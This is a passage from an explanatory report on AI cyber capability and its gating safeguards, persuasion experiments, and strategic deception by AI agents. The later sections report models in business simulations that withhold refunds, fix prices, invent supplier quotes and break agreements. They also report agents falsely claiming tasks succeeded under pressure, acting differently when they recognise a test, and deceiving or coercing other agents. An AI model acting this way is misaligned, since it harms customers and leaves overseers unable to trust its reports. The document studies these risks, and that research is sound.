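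Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results marked a new, faster trend because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

### Ahead of its earlier trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months), according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

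The index covers only cyber tests, so the jump does not show that cyber ability stopped tracking general capability, which may have sped up at the same time. Even if general capability rose steadily, the two could still be closely linked, because a long attack fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 90% of the time, and cannot retry, completes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the attack 38% of the time. A modest general improvement can therefore be enough to produce what looks like a leap in cyber ability.

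Cyber ability may also depend on some general abilities more than others. AISI estimates, using data from the research non-profit METR, that time horizons for software work have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is close to AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. If coding has improved faster than most abilities, an index covering many subjects would rise more slowly than coding ability. Cyber ability would then be most closely tied to coding and long autonomous work, abilities that many customers pay for.

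The ratio of cyber ability to general ability varies from model to model. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests, but it produced 131 working Firefox exploits while Mythos 5 produced 221. A model can therefore be very good at programming without being among the best at building exploits. But Opus 5 still produced six times as many as Opus 4.8. A developer that only avoids cyber training gets less cyber ability for a given level of general ability, but cyber ability still rises as general ability improves.

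### Training the ability down

Anthropic has also tried to reduce cyber ability directly. In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber ability without lowering other abilities. The model was better than Opus 4.6 at programming, particularly on the hardest tasks, and The Decoder reports that its accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%.

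Cyber ability seems to have stayed about the same from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, and Epoch AI lists 74% for Opus 4.6. The reduction may have cancelled out the gain that better programming would otherwise have brought. The scores could also be close because the strongest models are already near the highest score CyberGym allows in practice, as Epoch suspects.

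Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how well the reduction worked or how much it weakened the model's other skills. To measure both, the company would have to train the same model with and without the reduction, then compare the two versions on attacks, ordinary programming and writing secure code. Secure coding would probably decline most, since a model that cannot recognise a flaw in someone else's code is likely to miss the same flaw in its own.

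### One model, two levels of access

In practice, Anthropic relies mainly on gating. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have the same parameters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

Anthropic describes how the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 work:

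1. A *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal signals, screens every conversation and flags any that seem to involve cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block.
3. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. On the Firefox test, that would mean about 22 working exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 245 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers its safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to get around.

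Since Opus 5, the company has let every user search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that users install, because attackers often have nothing else to work from. This distinction makes sense for private software, whose source code outsiders can't see. For open-source software, it does much less to separate attackers from defenders, since both can easily read the source code. Carlini and colleagues found many of their most serious flaws in open-source software.

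Another option is to sell a model's results without letting customers direct the model freely. Claude Security, a product for businesses, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review.

### What the gate costs

When Anthropic released Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, it expected the model's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and admitted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The 5% includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and covers other subjects besides cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's claim that Fable 5.1 cut false positives, or wrongly blocked harmless requests, by 60%. If that is right, Fable 5.1 would wrongly block requests in fewer than 2% of sessions even if every Fable 5 block had been a mistake, and the true figure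 is probably much lower.

As with virology, an average over all users hides the loss to specialists. A novelist may never trigger a block, while someone whose job is to break into clients' networks with their permission may trigger one every day. These specialists can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some of the blocks. Anthropic also admits that Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless security work than Opus 5 does, because the company left a wider safety margin for a more dangerous model.

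The safeguards also use computing power, but the two-stage design limits how much. The probe needs little extra calculation because it reads signals the model has already produced, and the larger classifier runs only on what the probe flags. If the classifier uses a quarter as much computing power as generating the answer and the probe flags 5% of traffic, the classifier adds about 1.25% to the computing power the service uses, compared with 25% if it checked everything.

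Some of the drawbacks affect people outside Anthropic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that all Fable 5 users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, which is awkward for firms with confidential code. ITPro reports that Anthropic plans to let business customers keep that data on infrastructure they control. Independent testers had trouble finding out what Fable 5 could do because Opus 4.8 had answered some of their questions, and they had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart.

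### Does wide access favour defenders?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but they think attackers could have the advantage in the short run if developers release models carelessly. They compare language models with *fuzzers*, programs that feed software millions of random inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders.

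Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations as members, and puts Anthropic's contribution at $100 million of free use. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. At that price, $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 such searches. OpenAI also has a programme for defenders, called Daybreak.

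Early results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could the sudden rise in spending, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code when Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real.

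The curl result suggests that defenders who search first leave much less for attackers with similar models to find. But the flaws they find still have to be fixed, and when Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, partly because people had to check the serious reports before sending them on. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. Mythos Preview could turn flaws that were known but not yet widely patched into working exploits. A hospital with old equipment may take years to install patches that a large software company can install within days.

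*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that these models should not be restricted too heavily and that defenders should get them before attackers do. One of its examples is Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The paper also recommends structured access for the most capable cyber models, so it supports giving defenders a head start more than unrestricted release.

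How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up. If they stay on the trend Epoch measured, they will reach Mythos Preview's level about 7 months after its release. However, GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated networks within weeks. The evidence favours helping everyone find and repair flaws, because those skills are already widespread, but withholding help with exploiting flaws until defenders have had time to install repairs.

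No developer has shown that it can remove a model's ability to find flaws while keeping its ability to write good code, and the two probably cannot be separated. The ability to build exploits is easier to limit, since models of similar general ability differ widely in it, but nobody has published how training to reduce it affects a model's other abilities. Gating access is the remedy with the best evidence. It hinders most users little and security specialists much more, though nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that sells the models.

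## Persuasion

Persuading someone means changing what they believe or do by communicating with them. Teachers, doctors and charities do it every day, so a chatbot that persuades people isn't necessarily harming them. The harm comes when someone uses persuasion to spread falsehoods, swindle people or secretly influence an election. Honest and dishonest users want the same ability, as they do with finding software flaws.

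Models' ability to attack software rose steeply as they became better at programming, even where developers said they had not trained for it. Researchers have run tests with tens of thousands of volunteers to see whether persuasiveness also rises with general capability.

### Measuring a change of mind

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The topics were 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. Each participant went through three steps:

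1. The participant rated their agreement with three statements about one issue, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The participant exchanged between two and ten messages with a model. The model had instructions to argue for a fixed position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random.
3. The participant rated the same statements again.

A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the average final rating of the people who talked to it minus that of the control group. If the control group averages 50 and the people who talked to the model average 59, the effect is 9 percentage points. Many people may each have moved a little, so this doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

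Participants could leave after two messages and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed opinions by 2.94 points more in conversation than with a 200-word message, a 41% larger effect. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of its conversations remained.

### Larger models and better-tuned models

An earlier experiment, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), tested short messages written by 24 models on ten American political issues in a survey of 25,982 people. Each 2.7-fold increase in a model's parameters added 1.26 points on average, but some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best commercial models of the time. Larger models were more persuasive mostly because they wrote coherently and kept to the topic. The best models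 already scored the maximum on both, so the researchers expected further increases in size to make single messages little more persuasive.

The 2025 experiment found somewhat larger gains from scale in conversation. A tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Differences in developers' post-training could hide or exaggerate the effect of size, so the researchers gave a set of open models identical post-training, and the gain was 1.83 points. Models with their developers' own post-training showed no reliable gain from size.

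OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. They have about the same scale, but the later version was 3.50 points more persuasive. On the fitted trend, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get that gain from size alone. The later version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so they can't tell whether the company intended or expected the increase.

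| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training, GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| 100 times more compute (projected) | 3.19 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| 10 times more compute | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

### Tuning a model to persuade

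Hackenburg and colleagues also deliberately tuned models for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person would change their mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

Selecting among a model's possible replies made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike. A simpler method, training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, made no significant difference.

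*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which imitation did help. Its 835 American participants read texts instead of holding conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model trained only on conspiracy websites. Texts from GPT-4 did no better than neutral text. The two experiments had conflicting results about which method works, but both show that a small amount of extra training can make a small model more persuasive.

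Developers can leave out tuning for persuasion. An assistant that writes letters or explains tax rules does not need a reward model that predicts changes in political opinion. Nobody seems to have measured whether a model would lose other abilities without this tuning, but there is little reason to expect that, since the tuning is added to a model that already works. Avoiding persuasiveness altogether is harder. GPT-4o, for example, became much more persuasive through changes that may have had other purposes.

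### Facts, true and false

The eight strategies included telling stories, appealing to a person's moral values, and *deep canvassing*, which means drawing out someone's views before arguing. Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

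Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried three methods of tailoring. They gave the models or the reward model people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions also details such as age and political party. No method added more than a point.

The number of fact-checkable claims mattered more. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experiment's conditions. Among models post-trained by their developers, it accounted for 75%.

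When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Its accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version's. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

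The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and tuning. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.1 checkable claims each rather than 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate rather than 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. They also contained about three times as many accurate claims.

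The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product that developers might reduce without making the model less persuasive. Consistent with this, training on the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. A more truthful model would mislead people less but could still influence them as much.

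### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with skilled people in four experiments, which had 6,923 participants and ran between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

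The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the pension age. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all had instructions to rely on facts. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary participants to international debating champions. The best in each group except the ordinary participants could win up to £1,000.

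| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had even chosen the ten issues. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the models' average.

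The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The models' lead over them, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

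The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the coached debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In one condition, the researchers limited the models to about 51 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. This closed the gap between the models and the debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limits reduced the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and after controlling for it the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and models. This supports the 2025 result, but the limits also made replies shorter and slower, and either change could have affected persuasion in other ways.

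The chat system may have favoured the models. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer. The debaters managed about 34 words a minute, much slower than speech, so the models' lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation. People may also trust a friend or a local doctor more than the strangers in these experiments.

### Raising money for a charity

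In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve.

The June 2026 version of the paper reports that the model raised giving by 17.2 percentage points of the bonus over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4. The model's effect was therefore 2.7 times as large, which the paper rounds to "nearly 3x". A later version gives 21.3 and 6.6 points, a ratio of 3.2. These ratios are imprecise because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. In the June version, it could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and 12.8 points. The difference between the model and the canvassers is better established, at 10.8 points (95% interval 6.4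 to 15.1).

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers invited the participants back and gave those from the donation experiment another £1 to divide. The conversations no longer had a detectable effect on giving. The effects on political opinions had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than changing one's vote or making a regular donation.

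### What limits on speed and length would cost

People use chatbots largely because they get relevant information quickly, and this also seems to make the models persuasive. A developer could limit the length and speed of replies, but the experiment with the debaters shows that this would be a poor tradeoff. The limits reduced the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 of roughly 14 points, or 30%. They also removed two-thirds of the checkable claims and more than four-fifths of the words, and made users wait a minute and a half for each reply.

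Participants noticed the loss. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how well the partner understood them fell by about 7. A student or patient who wanted an explanation would lose a great deal, but the model would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

The limits also remove some persuasion that is not harmful. People who change their minds after hearing relevant and accurate facts may have good reason to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effect on society depends on how truthful AI is compared with the persuasion it replaces, and political campaigns are often selective or misleading too. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

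A provider could apply the limits only to political conversations, or only to customers who seem to be running a campaign. This would leave most users unaffected, but the provider would have to recognise these cases, as it does when it restricts access to cybersecurity skills. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is easier, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

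### Whether the tuning stays out

A developer that leaves persuasion training out of an open-weight model can't stop others from adding it. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which someone had already removed most refusals. The model still refused to make text more persuasive, but it complied after they trained it on conspiracy websites.

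The data may be a larger obstacle than the computing. At £12 an hour, the rate for participants in the 2026 experiments, 56,283 conversations of nine minutes each would cost about £100,000. AISI, which took part in both the 2025 and 2026 studies, does not share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because transcripts that record how far each person changed their mind could help someone train a persuasive model. But Dalmiere and colleagues used a smaller collection of arguments that Anthropic had published, and anyone can prompt a model to use facts without any training.

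A would-be manipulator must also reach people. The participants were paid for 9 to 14 minutes of attention, which few people would give to a political message from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how many people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

### How companies treat persuasion

OpenAI and Google disagree about where persuasion belongs in their safety rules. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version (2025) tracks three areas and leaves persuasion out. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

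To qualify under the 2025 framework, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion fits the last criterion badly, since influence on public opinion usually builds up slowly and the measured effects fade within months. Measuring persuasion is possible but slow, because it takes thousands of people.

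Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the decision a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. An anonymous researcher told Fortune the decision was reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons or cyberattacks.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. The company wrote it to meet legal requirements, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework defines three levels of danger for cyberattacks and for weapons but none for manipulation, and describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release. In August 2026, the company was preparing another version of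 its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A *critical capability level* is a point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments with human participants that measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. The company calls this level exploratory too.

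Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that seems close to the level gets a more detailed assessment and a response plan, which usually includes tighter security and limits on use. Google decides whether to repeat the full assessment for an updated model partly based on its size and general test scores, which might not reveal an increase in persuasiveness like GPT-4o's. The framework also lets Google consider whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. If a small open model can match a commercial one at persuasion, that provision could justify releasing a very persuasive model.

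OpenAI's approach suits persuasion that works by supplying information, because the harm then depends on how a customer uses that information. But monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models. Google's approach could catch an unusually persuasive model before release, provided the company tested for persuasiveness after each round of post-training.

Persuasion is partly a by-product and partly tied to general capability. Developers can leave out deliberate tuning for persuasion, probably with little loss to ordinary users, and may be able to reduce false claims without reducing usefulness. Large randomised experiments show how much this tuning adds to persuasiveness, but nobody has measured how much leaving it out would reduce other abilities. Anyone with an open-weight model and suitable data can also add the tuning. The persuasiveness that comes from supplying relevant facts quickly is much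 harder to remove. The one tested way of limiting it reduced persuasion by less than a third and removed most of the information users wanted.

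## Strategic planning and deception

*Strategic planning* means choosing actions based on how others are expected to respond, often over many moves. A buyer who delays an order because the supplier has to clear its warehouse by Friday is planning strategically, and so is a buyer who invents a cheaper offer from a rival. Both have worked out what the supplier believes and what it will probably do next.

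Deliberate deception requires the ability to picture the false belief that the other side will hold. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. Researchers have not settled whether model size, more training data or newer post-training made the difference.

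### Who else needs the ability

Many jobs require predicting what other people believe or will do. A project manager predicts which contractor will be late and what the others will do if the deadline moves. A negotiator looks for terms the other side will accept. A programmer anticipates what users, other programs and attackers will do with a new feature, and a researcher picks the experiment that would convince a sceptic. A teacher guesses what a pupil wrongly believes in order to correct it. A liar makes the same kind of guess about what someone believes in order to mislead them.

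Developers could filter much of the hazardous biology out of the training data because it appears in a small share of documents. But examples of people anticipating one another appear in emails, novels, court reports and discussions of code, so a filter that removed them all would probably leave too little text to train a useful model.

### Ability and inclination

A system can be able to plan against people without being inclined to. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call the two *capabilities* and *propensities*. A simple formula keeps them apart. Suppose an agent gives each possible action a the value

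V(a) = Σᵣ P(r | a) × G(a, r) − λ × H(a)

Here r is a possible response from the other side, P(r | a) is its probability, G is the agent's gain, and H is the harm or dishonesty in the action. The agent's ability is how well it thinks of good actions and estimates P. Its inclination depends on λ, the weight it gives to H, which is low for an agent that hardly minds lying. Language models don't literally calculate this, but the formula shows how ability and inclination can vary separately.

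An agent that buys drinks for a shop could honestly offer its supplier a longer contract, which has a 50% chance of saving $100, for an expected gain of $50. Or it could invent a rival's quote, which has a 60% chance of saving $150 and a 10% chance of angering the supplier at a cost of $200, for an expected gain of $70. Forbidding the lie would cost the shop $20 in expected gain. A better planner might notice that the supplier is overstocked and offer to collect the goods early, with a 70% chance of saving $160. This honest plan has an expected gain of $112, so forbidding the lie would cost nothing. But a better planner may also think of better lies, so greater ability can favor either honesty or deception.

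### A removable defect, or a useful means

Some see the inclination to deceive as a defect that developers introduce and can remove. In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace it to training, in which models imitate deceptive text, receive rewards that do not match what their developers wanted, and learn goals that carry over wrongly to new situations. If training is the cause, different training should help, and the model could keep the skills that deception would use.

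A capable planner may arrive at harmful means without any training in dishonesty, because those means serve ordinary goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, summarise the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of this argument. More resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action help with many tasks, so a system could seek them without being hostile. Uuk and colleagues cite a proof that, for agents trained by reward, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. However, the proof concerns optimal behaviour, and no one knows how closely a trained language model approximates it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every capable system must seek power.

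Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim, that deception has the same source as advanced reasoning, so removing it would damage a model's core intelligence. If they are right, stronger models should deceive more, and training a model to be honest should make it worse at other things. If the inclination to deceive is instead a removable defect, deception should vary with training and could fall while ability rises.

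### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the firm Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for one year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, prices and daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, and its score is averaged over five runs. The model is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

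TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 withheld refunds and coordinated prices with competitors. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly.

Opus 4.8 was an exception to the pattern. It was generally more capable than Opus 4.7 but showed less of one form of deception, most likely because Anthropic changed the training. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that it stopped making false refund promises and trying to dictate a competitor's prices. It still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentator's summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that its honesty had improved "quite a bit across the board".

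Opus 4.8 also earned less, perhaps because it was honest, but there are other explanations. At its highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory of the business more than twice as often. It also did poorly on another Andon Labs test. Anthropic found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, for example against instructions hidden in the text it reads, which could make it more vulnerable to dishonest suppliers. Separating these causes would require running the same model with and without a firm rule against deception.

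Even a clear fall in profit would overstate the loss from removing collusion. When a cartel ends, the owner loses money that was being transferred from customers, but the service is no worse.

The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In competition with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price-fixing, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average of $11,182 in a year of competition with other agents, while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

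The most profitable models were usually among the less honest ones, as Chen and colleagues would expect, but the sample included only a handful of models, nearly all from one company. The instruction to do whatever it takes also makes it hard to tell whether a model is inclined to cheat or thinks its owner has asked it to.

### Deception under pressure

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that compares a model's usual behaviour with its behaviour under temptation. It has 1,532 tasks, each in two versions with the same facts and tools. The neutral version contains only routine requirements. The other adds one inducement, which can be a threat (such as replacement for missing a deadline), a reward, a gap in the checks, or a conflict between goals. An agent counts as deceptive if it misrepresents what it has seen, for example by reporting a successful download after a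 tool has shown that the file does not exist.

Inducements raised deception in all nine models and all three kinds of task. On average, the rate rose by 42 percentage points in tasks with tools, 28 in coding and 56 in long tasks where the facts change along the way. The table compares models from the same developer under inducement, with the cheaper model first:

| Models | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
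|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 5 | 67% → 36% | 28% → 64% | 97% → 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% → 37% | 27% → 32% | 85% → 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% → 81% | 44% → 22% | 98.5% → 99.5% |

The stronger model deceived more often in four of the nine comparisons and less often in the other five, so capability alone does not explain these differences. The developer seems to matter more. In long tasks without inducement, Opus 5 was deceptive 58% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%, although both were among the strongest models tested.

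However, a low rate in ordinary conditions is little reassurance. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, misled in only 3% of the neutral long tasks but in 99.6% of the induced ones, the highest rate of all. This supports the reply that a planner adopts harmful means when they become useful, and shows why a developer who tests only routine tasks could believe the defect is gone.

The judge in these tests was another model, Claude Fable 5. Its verdict matched the combined verdict of human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases, and it was stricter than they were about subtle concealment.

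*AgentDecept* (2026) also puts agents under pressure, including GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than most of the others tested. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. The paper suggests that some models more readily report an intended or half-finished action as a success, while others admit what they have not done. This kind of misreporting needs little strategy, and training could plausibly correct it.

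Some evidence points in the other direction. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, and larger models did so substantially more often than smaller ones. Deceiving an evaluator requires a model to notice the evaluator, so this kind of deception may depend more on ability than a false progress report does.

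### Agents that influence other agents

As companies give agents work that involves other agents, a strategy may target a machine. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed one agent to steer another by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without this instruction.

In one setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent told to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. Persuasion raised this to 36.3%, but 34.9% of those negotiations ended with no meeting, mostly because the persuader turned down a compromise. With coercion, the agent got its slot in 53.5% of runs and reached no deal in 44.7%, though these runs allowed fewer turns, which probably raised the number of failures. With deception, it got its slot in 69.7% of runs and reached no deal in only 13.4%. A bargaining partner can see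 a threat and refuse, but often can't check a lie about someone's calendar.

In another setting, two agents worked on a research problem and shared a forum. One had a hidden instruction to steer the other in an unproductive direction. As a result, the share of runs in which the second agent changed course rose by 21 percentage points, and by more than 62 when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. Skill at misdirecting another agent did not closely follow general capability here. Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheap model, was among the effective attackers, while the more advanced GPT-5.4 had little or no effect.

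Because the researchers asked for the behaviour, the successes measure the models' ability, while the refusals give some evidence of their inclination. Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of the 2,221 runs in which it was instructed to coerce, and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. In tests where one agent needed another's approval, Opus 4.6 won it in 18% of runs, the same rate as Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that threatened in 98% of its runs. Holding back from threats therefore does not seem to have made Opus 4.6 less successful.

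But Opus 4.6 also withheld refunds and fixed prices in the vending simulation, so a developer can apparently train out one harmful method and leave others in place. Smith and colleagues also found false claims in 57% of the approval runs in which agents were told to persuade without making anything up, compared with 3.5% of the runs with no instruction to influence. Some of these claims may have been mistakes, but a rise that large suggests that the goal of persuading made the agents more likely to lie despite the rule.

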